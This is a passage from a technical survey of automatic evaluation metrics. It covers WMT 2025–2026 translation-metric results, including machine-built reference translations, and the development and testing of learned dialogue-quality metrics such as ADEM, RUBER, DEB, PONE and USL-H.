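People did clearly better than metrics where the problem was the wrong language or script. In the other three languages, such translations were rarer and people often disagreed about them, so metrics did about as well. The Arabic figure overstates how well metrics did, because many got exactly 76%, the same as the sentinel that never sees the translation. They presumably got that score by flagging everything, which would mean that about three in five of the Arabic translations scored below 10.

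### Finding the errors

In another 2025 task, metrics had to mark the exact characters that were wrong and label each error minor or major. The score was a character-level F1, with half credit for a correctly marked character with the wrong severity. For example, if an annotator marks only "Spanish" (7 characters) as a major error in the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", a metric that marks "speak Spanish" (13 characters) as major has a precision of 7/13 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.70. If it labels the same span minor, precision and recall are both halved and F1 falls to 0.35.

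Every participating team used a large language model. Lavie and colleagues report that the systems still fell well short of a second human annotator and that results varied a lot between languages. The task is hard partly because errors look so different across languages. In translations into Maasai, annotators often marked the whole segment, frequently because the translation system had invented text, while errors in Czech–German and English–Italian were mostly short and isolated. A system that learns one of these patterns will do badly on languages with the other.

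*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examined one cause of low precision. On seven language pairs from WMT25, xCOMET-XL marked an average of 6.77 errors per paragraph, compared with 0.72 for one human annotator. In languages written partly or wholly with Chinese characters, xCOMET marked about 40 times as many errors as people did. It also tended to label errors as major or critical when people considered them minor. The number of errors xCOMET found in a translation correlated only weakly with the translation's human score (−0.14, compared with −0.69 for the number people found). Annotators miss errors too, as the more thorough RATE procedure showed, so some of xCOMET's extra marks may be right. But if most of them were, xCOMET's error count should predict the human score better than it does.

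The 2025 round also had a task on correcting translations. Systems could improve the translations but had difficulty doing so with few changes. WMT dropped this task in 2026.

### How WMT made the references for 2026

WMT (2026) replaced newly written references with corrected or machine-made ones. Ten language pairs in the general translation task had no human translation.

Kanojia and colleagues built the machine-made references. They produced them for those ten pairs and for six others that had human translations for comparison, a total of 3,277 documents. The procedure had four steps:

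1. Seven language models translated every document under up to five different prompts, which gave about 80,000 candidate translations.
2. Three reference-free metrics (MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL) scored every candidate.
3. A program chose one candidate per document, after discarding any that had damaged the document's formatting.
4. GPT-5.5 corrected the choice if its estimated quality was especially low.

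The first version of the selection program averaged the ranks from two of the metrics. When the researchers ran a language identifier over its choices, it flagged 154 documents as in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Nine of the 154 were false alarms because the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay. None of the three metrics had detected the problem, and some of the wrong-language translations scored highest among the candidates for their document.

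The final version combines the metric score with a penalty:

$$F(c) = z(c) - 3\,p(c)$$

Here *z* is the candidate's MetricX score, standardised among the candidates for the same document so that higher is better. The penalty applies only if the identifier classifies the candidate as being in the wrong language, and *p* is its confidence. Suppose a fluent Russian translation has a *z* of 1.2 and a correct Kazakh one has 0.9. Without the penalty, the Russian translation ranks higher. If the identifier classifies it as Russian with 99% confidence, the penalty lowers the translation's score to −1.77, and the Kazakh one ranks higher. Among candidates within 0.1 of the best, the program chose the one with the fewest critical errors according to xCOMET. The identifier found no wrong-language documents in the final selection.

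The researchers relied on MetricX because of its results on the human ratings from WMT25. Across 37 systems and seven language pairs, its ranking of systems had an average Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking, compared with 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. For pairs of translations of the same text, each metric matched the human preference only 56 to 58% of the time. Any single choice of reference was therefore not much better than choosing at random between reasonable candidates.

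WMT's annotators later rated these references along with the competing systems. Averaged over segments, the references scored 75.8 out of 100 and ranked thirteenth of 44. Their quality depended heavily on which model had produced the chosen candidate. They were within about two points of the six strongest systems where the program had picked a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 14 to 17 points behind where it had picked one by a smaller open model. The texts in the second group were no harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both groups. The loss came from the selection step, in which a metric scored the weaker translation higher.

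On the segments that also had a human translation from scratch, the human translation scored 83.7 and the machine-made reference scored 78.0. For news, however, the machine-made references were statistically indistinguishable from human corrections of machine output.

### Whether the new references favoured word matching

If a reference is made from machine output, BLEU and chrF could overrate systems built on similar models, because those systems tend to choose words similar to the reference's whatever their quality. Kanojia and colleagues found a clear case of this with GPT-5.5, which produced 23% of the references. It had the highest chrF score of any system measured against them, but human raters placed it eighth.

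This bias didn't make chrF's overall ranking of systems less accurate. The researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF on 1,363 segments, once with the machine-made references and once with human translations from scratch. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. Over all 16 language pairs it was lower, at 0.63. The result is a little surprising after 2025, when chrF did much worse in the language pairs with poor references. But the 2025 comparison was between different languages, while this one is better controlled because it used the same segments for both kinds of reference. It covers only chrF and the ranking of whole systems.

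The official results also give little sign of an advantage for word matching. The next table compares SPA in 2025 and 2026 for five baselines that took part in both years.

| Metric | Uses references | SPA, 2025 | SPA, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.526 | 0.724 | +0.198 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.862 | +0.153 |
| spBLEU | yes | 0.784 | 0.885 | +0.101 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.890 | +0.101 |
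| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.858 | +0.088 |

CometKiwi, which doesn't use references, gained the most. If the new references had mainly helped word matching, the largest gains should have been in chrF and spBLEU, which is BLEU computed on pieces of words to make it easier to use across languages. The higher scores probably have more to do with the choice of languages and systems, although CometKiwi also had the most room to improve.

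The bias from fully machine-made references was also limited because only one of the eight priority language pairs in the main results, English–Indonesian, was among the ten pairs without any human translation. The other seven were Czech into German and Vietnamese, Chinese into Japanese, and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Northern Sámi. Their references were presumably machine translations that people had corrected. Those can share the same bias, because a corrected translation keeps much of the original system's wording, but nobody has yet tested them the way Kanojia and colleagues tested theirs.

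### The results of 2026

The human standard in 2026 was cESA. Kanojia and colleagues report that WMT's annotators made 102,060 judgments of 48 systems and marked 561,481 errors, about half of them major. For single segments, the organisers replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with pairwise difference Pearson (PDP).

*Hy-MT3* reprints these results from the organisers' findings paper, averaged over the eight priority pairs:

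| Metric | Uses references | PDP, segment level | SPA, system level | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10, an ensemble | yes | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | yes | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| GEMBA-poly, with Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
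| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The best prompted judge was only 0.034 ahead of chrF at the system level but 0.135 ahead on single segments. In 2025, by contrast, prompted judges were strong on systems and weak on segments. Newer models probably explain part of the reversal. The change of measure probably contributed too, because PDP rewards detecting serious errors and doesn't specifically penalize ties. Determining how much each contributed would require scores for the same judges under both measures.

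Prompting alone isn't enough to make a good metric. GEMBA-poly, which used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, did worse than chrF at both levels. On single segments, it scored 0.226 lower than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The organisers subtitled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The rows Tencent reprinted don't show which compact models did well. The subtitle's claim fits Guttmann and colleagues' system-level results, but not their results on single segments.

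### Finding translations that need no correction

The new task in 2026 required a simpler judgment than the others. Participants labelled each segment 1 if the translation was error-free and 0 if it was not. A company could publish the error-free segments directly and send only the rest to a translator. For their entry, Garland and Berger used a definition close to WMT's, counting a translation as error-free if it had no marked errors and a score of at least 85.

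Accuracy would be a misleading measure here if most segments belong to one class. WMT therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient. With *TP* and *TN* for the segments correctly labelled error-free and faulty, *FP* for faulty segments labelled error-free, and *FN* for error-free ones labelled faulty,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments are error-free. A program that labels every segment faulty is right 90% of the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) counts as 0 because its labels don't distinguish error-free segments from faulty ones. Another program correctly identifies 60 of the error-free segments but also labels 40 faulty ones error-free. Its accuracy is 92%, and its MCC is 0.56.

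The measure treats the two classes alike, but the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Labelling a good translation as faulty wastes a few minutes of a translator's time, while labelling a faulty one as good could show a patient the wrong dosage. In the example, 40% of the segments that the program accepts contain errors, far too many for most purposes. WMT also planned to report precision, which is more relevant to a company that wants to publish translations without checking them.

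WMT provided no training data specific to this task. WMT also automatically entered teams from the error-marking task, converting their output into scores and labels. A metric that marks too many errors, as xCOMET did on the 2025 data, would label very few segments error-free.

### Which conclusions held

Four baselines appear in the published results of 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The first column gives average ranks, where lower is better, and the others give average scores, where higher is better. Values can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

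| Metric | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET-22 | 1.32 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.736 |
| CometKiwi | 2.70 | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
| BERTScore | 3.88 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.677 |
| chrF | 4.70 | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.746 |

The metrics in this table ranked in the same order in 2022 and 2024, with chrF last. chrF came first in 2025, on average over the 14 language pairs with references, and again in 2026, on average over the eight priority pairs. The advantage of trained metrics over word matching, which the organisers had confirmed year after year, therefore depended on the conditions of those earlier years: expert MQM ratings, three language pairs at a time, and languages with plenty of text to learn from. It might still hold under those conditions.

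MetricX-25 was trained on more recent data than COMET-22 and CometKiwi, which could have helped it, but in 2025 it was still behind chrF at both levels.

BERTScore ranked third on single segments in 2025, but in 2026 it was well behind both chrF and COMET-22 on them. Reference translations clearly helped in 2025, when professionals had written them, but the two best 2026 entries in Tencent's table used none. A strong language model may gain little from a reference that a similar model wrote or drafted.

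Prompted judges' success at ranking systems has lasted longer. GEMBA-MQM had the highest system-level accuracy in 2023, and prompted judges led again in 2025 and 2026, when the languages, annotation methods and underlying models were different. The advice to stop using BLEU also holds up, in that some learned metric has clearly beaten it in every recent round. But a developer who followed that advice by switching to COMET-22 would have ranked the 2025 systems less accurately than with BLEU.

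## Learned metrics for dialogue

Learned metrics for dialogue are older than BLEU. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T wanted to compare telephone services that gave callers information such as train times. In *PARADISE*, they proposed predicting a caller's satisfaction from measurements of the call.

A train enquiry has a correct outcome. The caller and the system have to agree on the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. Task success is the kappa between the details they settled on and the correct ones. Costs are things that a good call keeps low, such as the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings. The predicted performance is

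$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here κ is task success, each *c* is a cost, and 𝒩 converts a measure into standard deviations above or below its average. Researchers have people make test calls and fill in a satisfaction survey, then use linear regression to find the weights α and *w* that best predict the survey answers, so later calls need no survey.

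Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data. System A confirms every detail with a separate question, while system B confirms one detail as it asks for the next. A gets more details right (an average κ of 0.83, against 0.66 for B), but its calls average 27 repair utterances, against 10 for B. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. A is 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above on repairs, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. B's performance is +0.44, so the callers in this example prefer B's quicker calls even though it gets fewer details right.

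Researchers later applied PARADISE to real services for email, voice dialling and train times. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the method could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between different groups of users. Weights fitted on one service predicted ratings much better for the train service than for voice dialling. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as by then mainly a baseline, because newer chatbots are too complex for it. Casual conversation also has no correct outcome from which to compute κ.

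### ADEM

Several of the researchers who had shown that BLEU fails on dialogue then built a metric to predict human ratings of casual replies directly. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) described this metric, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. They collected 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations, with one reply per conversation from each of four sources: two retrieval systems, a neural network and human writers. Crowd workers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5, with one rating per reply.

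ADEM turns the context, the reference and the reply into vectors. It uses recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a summary of what they have read. One network reads the words of each utterance, and a second reads the resulting utterance vectors in order. Lowe and colleagues first trained both networks as part of a chatbot that predicted the next utterance, which required no ratings. They then fixed the networks and compressed each vector from 2,000 numbers to 50. For a context *c*, reference *r* and reply *r̂*, the score is

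$$\text{score}(c, r, \hat r) = \frac{c^\top M\,\hat r + r^\top N\,\hat r - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The first term is large when the reply's vector, after the matrix *M* has adjusted it, points in a similar direction to the context's. The second term compares the reply with the reference in the same way, using *N*. Both matrices start as identity matrices, which leave the vectors unchanged, and the constants α and β bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. Training uses the ratings only to adjust *M* and *N*, by reducing the squared error. With vectors of 50 numbers, it fits 5,000 parameters to 2,872 examples.

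The table shows correlations with the human ratings on 616 replies to conversations that ADEM had not seen.

| Metric | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.15 |
| ADEM, context only | 0.36 |
| ADEM, reference only | 0.36 |
| ADEM | 0.44 |

ADEM's average score for each source of replies had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human rating. But there were only four sources, one of them human, which is too few for a stable correlation.

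A more practical test was to leave one source out of the training data and score only its replies. The average correlation was 0.13, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.03. Part of this drop is probably due to the test, since replies from one source vary less in quality than replies from all four. Even so, a developer with a new chatbot needs to score replies from a single source that was not in the training data.

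ADEM also avoided extreme scores. One conversation ended with the question "were the oysters worth the wait?" The reply "they were!" got 5 from the human rater and 3.1 from ADEM. The vague reply "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it." got 3 from the rater and 3.4 from ADEM. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error loss, which penalizes a wrong extreme score so heavily that predictions near the average are safer. They also warn that people often rate generic replies highly because such replies suit many contexts, and that a metric trained on those ratings will do the same.

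### How altered replies fooled it

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested the metric on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. They made a simple change to each reply and scored it again with ADEM.

| Reply | Average ADEM score | Scored above the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
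| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM, a learned metric for dialogue, gave the reversed version of a reply a higher score about half the time, even though reversing a reply makes it unreadable. A chatbot that answered everything with "fantastic! how are you?" would have outscored most of the human replies. Repeating the context back earned an average score of 3.03.

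Sai and colleagues then used ADEM's parameters to calculate which reply vector would score between 4.6 and 4.9 in a given conversation, and searched 470,000 real tweets for ones with similar vectors. The best tweets they found averaged 3.62. People rated 250 of the replies that ADEM scored highest, and gave them an average of only 1.9 out of 5.

ADEM's scores for the original replies had a standard deviation of only 0.34. ADEM also ranked the reversed and irrelevant replies wrongly, which is more damaging evidence than the narrow range, because a metric could score replies within a narrow range and still rank them correctly.

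One cause is the formula, which makes the score a linear function of the reply's vector when the context and reference are fixed. If it correctly gives two very different replies a 5, it must also give a 5 to any reply whose vector lies halfway between theirs, whatever its content. Sai and colleagues also argue that training with formulas that multiply vectors pushes those vectors close together. This seems less convincing for ADEM, because Lowe and colleagues fixed the networks that produce the vectors before training the formula.

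### Learning from real conversations

ADEM needed new ratings for each new kind of conversation. *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by training on the conversations alone. The actual reply is a positive example, and a reply picked at random from another conversation is a negative one, on the assumption that it won't fit. This method, called negative sampling, can supply millions of examples without any ratings.

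RUBER combines two scores. The referenced score uses word embeddings to compare the reply with the reference. RUBER represents each text as a vector containing the largest and smallest values in each embedding dimension across all the text's words, then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Very common words tend to have embeddings near zero, so rarer words have more influence on the score.

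The unreferenced score uses a neural network that reads only the previous utterance *q* and the reply. For a true reply *r* and a random reply *r*⁻, the loss is

$$J = \max\{0,\; \Delta - s(q, r) + s(q, r^-)\}$$

The true reply has to score higher than the random one by at least the margin Δ. If Δ is 0.5, the true reply scores 0.8 and the random one scores 0.6, the loss is 0.3. If the random reply scores 0.2 instead, the loss is zero, and the network learns nothing more from that pair.

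A program rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them. If a good reply differs from the reference, its referenced score might be 0.2 and its unreferenced score 0.9. The minimum is then 0.2, the geometric mean 0.42, the arithmetic mean 0.55 and the maximum 0.9. Tao and colleagues tried all four methods on replies from a retrieval system and a neural chatbot, both trained on a Chinese online forum. Nine volunteers rated the replies from 0 to 2.

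| Score | Retrieval system | Neural chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Referenced | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Unreferenced | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Blend, minimum | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Blend, arithmetic mean | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blend, maximum | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| One volunteer against another, average | 0.49 | 0.47 |

These are Pearson correlations. Taking the maximum of the two scores was too lenient, because a reply could score high by doing well on either test. The unreferenced score accounted for most of the metric's correlation with human judgments. A successor, BERT-RUBER, which used BERT's embeddings, correlated better with those judgments when it did not use the reference.

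### What telling true replies from random ones measures

Most of RUBER's successors are yes-or-no classifiers that estimate the probability that a reply is the true one. With equal numbers of true and random replies, a perfectly trained classifier would give this score:

$$s(c, r) = \frac{p(r \mid c)}{p(r \mid c) + p(r)}$$

Here *p*(*r* | *c*) is how often people give the reply *r* in context *c*, and *p*(*r*) is how often they give it overall. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 1% of all replies but 10% of replies to a certain kind of question. After such a question, its ideal score is 0.10/0.11, or 0.91. The score measures how typical a reply is of its context, which is related to quality but distinct from it, so a rude or false reply would also score well if people often wrote it in that context.

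In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) built a metric called DEB by training BERT further on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges. They also had annotators write adversarial replies, which borrow words from the conversation but make no sense as answers. For example, when someone boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, an adversarial reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

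The first two columns of the table show how accurately metrics trained on random negatives separated good replies from random and adversarial ones, where guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings of 500 chatbot replies.

| Metric | Against random | Against adversarial | Human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-RUBER's scorer | 75% | 60% | 0.01 |
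| RUBER's scorer | 78% | 65% | 0.13 |
| RUBER's scorer, larger | 82% | 69% | 0.26 |
| DEB | 88% | 67% | 0.52 |

The metrics that were better at rejecting random replies also agreed better with people, so the training task is a useful stand-in for quality. But BERT-RUBER was right three times out of four on random replies, and its scores still had no relation to people's ratings. It did much better in some other tests, so this result partly reflects the dataset. All four metrics had trouble with the adversarial replies, probably because random replies rarely share words with the context and a metric can reject most of them on that basis alone.

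### Harder negative examples

One remedy was to train on negative examples that are harder to reject. Sai and colleagues compared three sets of training data. Each cell gives accuracy against random replies, followed by accuracy against adversarial ones.

| Negatives used in training | BERT-RUBER's scorer | DEB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 75% / 60% | 88% / 67% |
| Adversarial | 60% / 88% | 86% / 82% |
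| Both | 74% / 87% | 89% / 93% |

BERT-RUBER's scorer became much worse at rejecting random replies when it was trained with only adversarial negatives. It may have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, treating shared words as a sign of a bad reply. DEB did best when trained on both random and adversarial negatives. Adversarial replies are expensive to write, but adding them for only 100 conversations raised the share that DEB correctly rejected from 46% to 71%.

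Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, found harder negatives without paying anyone to write them. Their program draws candidates at random and compares each one's BERT embedding with that of the true reply. It then picks a candidate with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\cos(v_r,\, v_n)/t}$$

where *v* with the subscript *r* is the true reply's vector and *v* with the subscript *n* the candidate's. A small temperature *t* strongly favours similar replies. At *t* = 0.1, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is 20 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.6. In one example, the true reply is "I'm an engineer at IBM." The program picked "I used to work as a teacher", while a random draw gave a remark about heavy smoking.

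A similar reply may also be a good one. The sentence about teaching is a sensible answer to a question about your career, but it would be labeled as a bad reply in the training data. Even random draws have this problem to some extent. When people checked 500 of the random negatives used for DEB, about 5% were not clearly irrelevant.

PONE also adds positive examples, because each conversation has only one recorded reply. A chatbot writes five more replies for each context. Since some of these are bad, PONE's scorer labels them as good or bad, trains on the new labels, and repeats this until the labels stop changing. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings for two chatbots trained on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and one trained on Tencent's Chinese data. The middle rows show results for versions with only one of the two additions and no relabelling.

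| Metric | DailyDialog, first chatbot | DailyDialog, second chatbot | Tencent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Harder negatives only | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Extra positives only | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| PONE | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The extra positives helped more than the harder negatives in all three cases, though each column comes from only 100 rated replies. PONE also scored some generic replies closer to the human ratings. For example, a chatbot asked to "tell me a little bit about yourself" answered "Ok, thank you very much". On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT-RUBER gave this reply 0.99 and PONE gave it 0.29, while the human rating was 0.20.

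### Damaged replies and the order of turns

Random replies are usually grammatical, so a metric can learn to separate them from good replies without learning to detect bad grammar. When Sai and colleagues reversed the word order of good replies, BERT-RUBER's scorer still accepted 80% of them, and DEB accepted 60%.

In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) trained the metric MAUDE on two kinds of negative examples. They damaged the true reply by shuffling, dropping or repeating its words, and they took random replies from other conversations. They also translated the true reply into another language and back, and used the result as an extra positive example so that the metric would learn to accept different wording.

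MAUDE needs no reference, so it can score a live conversation. A smaller version of BERT converts each turn into a vector, and a recurrent network processes these vectors in order to produce a context vector. The metric then compares the context vector with the reply's vector, using products and differences much as COMET does.

Replacing a true reply with one that repeated words lowered MAUDE's score by 0.87 on average, shuffling the true reply's words lowered it by 0.73, and substituting a random reply lowered it by only 0.29. MAUDE was much better at detecting damaged text than irrelevant replies, but modern chatbots rarely produce text with shuffled words.

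Sinha and colleagues also averaged MAUDE's scores over whole conversations and compared them with ratings that other researchers had collected. The correlation was 0.73 for how inquisitive a chatbot was, but 0.21 for whether it made sense and −0.04 for whether it avoided repetition. A chatbot that repeats itself stays on topic, which may be why this kind of metric doesn't give it a lower score. Averaged over eight qualities, the correlation was 0.24, barely above the 0.23 for the same design without the network that runs across turns.

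GRADE and DynaEval represent the conversation as a graph, a set of points with links between them. The points stand for topics in GRADE and turns in DynaEval. A link can connect the first turn directly with the ninth, whereas a recurrent network must carry the information through every turn in between. *FineD-Eval* (2022) describes other metrics of the period, including D-score, which uses one model for fluency, coherence, logical consistency and meaning, and DEAM, which scores the coherence of a whole dialogue.

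### Separate scores for separate qualities

Another remedy was to measure different qualities of a reply separately. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, describe USR, which combines three kinds of model. A language model measures fluency by hiding the reply's words one at a time and measuring how well it can predict them. A second model checks whether the reply is relevant, and a third checks whether it uses the facts supplied. USR's final score is a weighted average.

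Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, thought that a plain average was wrong, because interesting detail is worthless in a reply that makes no sense. Their metric, USL-H, arranges the qualities in a hierarchy of understandability *U*, sensibleness *S* and likability *L*:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 s_U + \alpha_2 s_S + \alpha_3\, s_S\, s_L$$

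A BERT model trained to recognise damaged utterances gives the first score. Another, trained to tell the true next utterance from a random one, gives the second. The third, likability, can be any quality that matters for the purpose. Phy and colleagues mainly used specificity. They measured it by how hard the words were for a language model to predict, assuming that a specific reply contains at least one uncommon word.

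In this constructed example, someone asks "What did you think of the museum?" All the scores are invented, and the three weights are equal.

| Reply | U | S | L | Plain average | USL-H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I don't know. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The dinosaur hall was superb, but skip the café. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The 8:15 to Leeds leaves from platform four. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

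"I don't know" passes the relevance test as easily as the good reply, since people often say it after such a question. Only the specificity score separates the two. But the sentence about the train also scores well on specificity, and a plain average ranks it just below "I don't know". USL-H removes most of that sentence's credit for specificity because its sensibleness score is low.

Four volunteers rated 250 replies, and their ratings support the hierarchy. Extra detail raised a reply's overall rating if the reply made sense, but hardly changed it otherwise. USL-H had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the overall ratings, compared with 0.63 for a plain average of the same three scores and 0.69 for the sensibleness score alone. USL-H exceeded 0.69, reaching 0.70, only when Phy and colleagues chose the weights by regression on the volunteers' ratings, much as Walker and colleagues had done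 in 1997, so that version is not entirely unsupervised.

The hierarchy is more useful when the purpose changes. Phy and colleagues replaced specificity with a score for emotion, then used each version to pick the best of 100 chatbot replies in each of 50 contexts. People judged which reply made more sense and showed more understanding of the speaker's feelings. They preferred the new version's choice 30 times and the old version's four times, with 16 ties.

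FED, which Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi introduced in 2020, uses a chatbot's language model to judge 18 qualities of dialogue, with no separate model for each. It calculates how likely certain follow-up remarks, written in advance by people, are to come next. To judge whether a reply was interesting, for example, a program could compare the likelihood of "Tell me more!" with that of "You're boring me." If the complaint is more likely than usual, the reply was probably dull. A possible weakness is that the model learned from what people actually write, and many people who are bored change the subject instead of complaining.

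### When every reply is relevant

Relevance helps distinguish good replies from bad ones only when some of the replies are irrelevant. In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) trained a supervised metric on human ratings. It is a classifier that predicts whether a reply is engaging, meaning that it makes people want to continue the conversation.

The researchers took their ratings mainly from a chatbot competition in which people had rated whole conversations from 0 to 5, and gave every exchange the rating of its conversation. This is crude, since a good conversation can contain dull moments, but on a sample of 297 exchanges the assigned ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with ratings of the exchanges themselves. They then trained the classifier further on 300 newly labelled exchanges from DailyDialog.

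They tested it on 300 other contexts, each with a chatbot's reply and the original human reply. Many of the chatbot's replies were off topic, while most of the human ones were relevant. The relevance score came from BERT-RUBER. The table gives Pearson correlations with ratings of overall quality.

| Replies | Relevance | Engagement | Average of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
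| Human | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All 600 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The relevance score was nearly useless on the human replies. Most of them scored high, and people's ratings depended on something else. For example, "OK. Anything else?" scored 0.84, but people rated it 0.42. Averaging the two scores helped only on the mixed set. On either half alone, the average did worse than the better of the two scores.

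Chatbots' replies are now almost always relevant, so the human row is the better guide to how a relevance score would perform today. In 2022, Mehri and colleagues similarly expected evaluation to move from fluency and relevance to qualities such as common sense and coherence over a long conversation. Training on random replies does little to teach a metric to judge either of these. Some researchers looked for training data closer to people's preferences. The metric DialogRPT, for example, was trained on the upvotes and replies that Reddit comments received. With prompted judges, researchers could later describe the desired quality in words instead.

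## What tests of dialogue metrics found

Most developers of dialogue metrics tested them on data they chose themselves, so readers can't compare the published correlations. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) therefore ran 23 metrics on the same ten collections of rated dialogue.

### Rankings that changed with the data

The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings for some of these metrics. The first four columns cover single replies and the last covers whole conversations. The FED collection, which shares its name with a metric, has no references, so METEOR and BERTScore can't score it.

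| Metric | Topical-Chat | ConvAI2 | Twitter | FED, replies | FED, conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.32 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.34 | – | – |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| DynaEval | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

GRADE was the best of all the metrics on ConvAI2 but one of the worst on Twitter, where BERTScore, a metric made for general text, came first. Yeh and colleagues attribute much of this to the chatbots that wrote the replies. Simple models wrote the Topical-Chat and Twitter replies, and a bad reply from a simple model is often so far off topic that it shares no words with the reference. Word matching did much worse on the ConvAI2 replies, which came from stronger models.

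Metrics also tended to do best on data from their own developers. USR ranked first on Topical-Chat and GRADE ranked first on ConvAI2, and each metric's developers had collected the ratings. HolisticEval, which combines scores for coherence, fluency and self-consistency, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.76 on its developers' dataset and −0.12 on Topical-Chat. Part of that gap arises because people rated only coherence in the first dataset and overall quality in the second. But developers also train metrics on the same kind of conversation they test them on, and adjust the settings until the results look good.

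Many of the metrics built on BERT also got worse as the context before a reply grew longer, while some built on GPT-2 got better. That context averages 23 words in the ConvAI2 data and 87 in FED.

The average of all the metrics beat the best single metric on Topical-Chat (0.47 against 0.42) and nearly matched it on ConvAI2. On one set of everyday conversations, however, the average reached only 0.15, compared with 0.36 for DEB.

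### DSTC10: public data and hidden data

The tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge tested whether metrics would work on data their developers had not seen. The organisers gave nine teams 14 public collections of dialogues, with ratings of 37 qualities, and then scored the teams' metrics on five hidden collections (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021, *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*). Teams could not train a model directly on human quality ratings, because the organisers expected such models to overfit.

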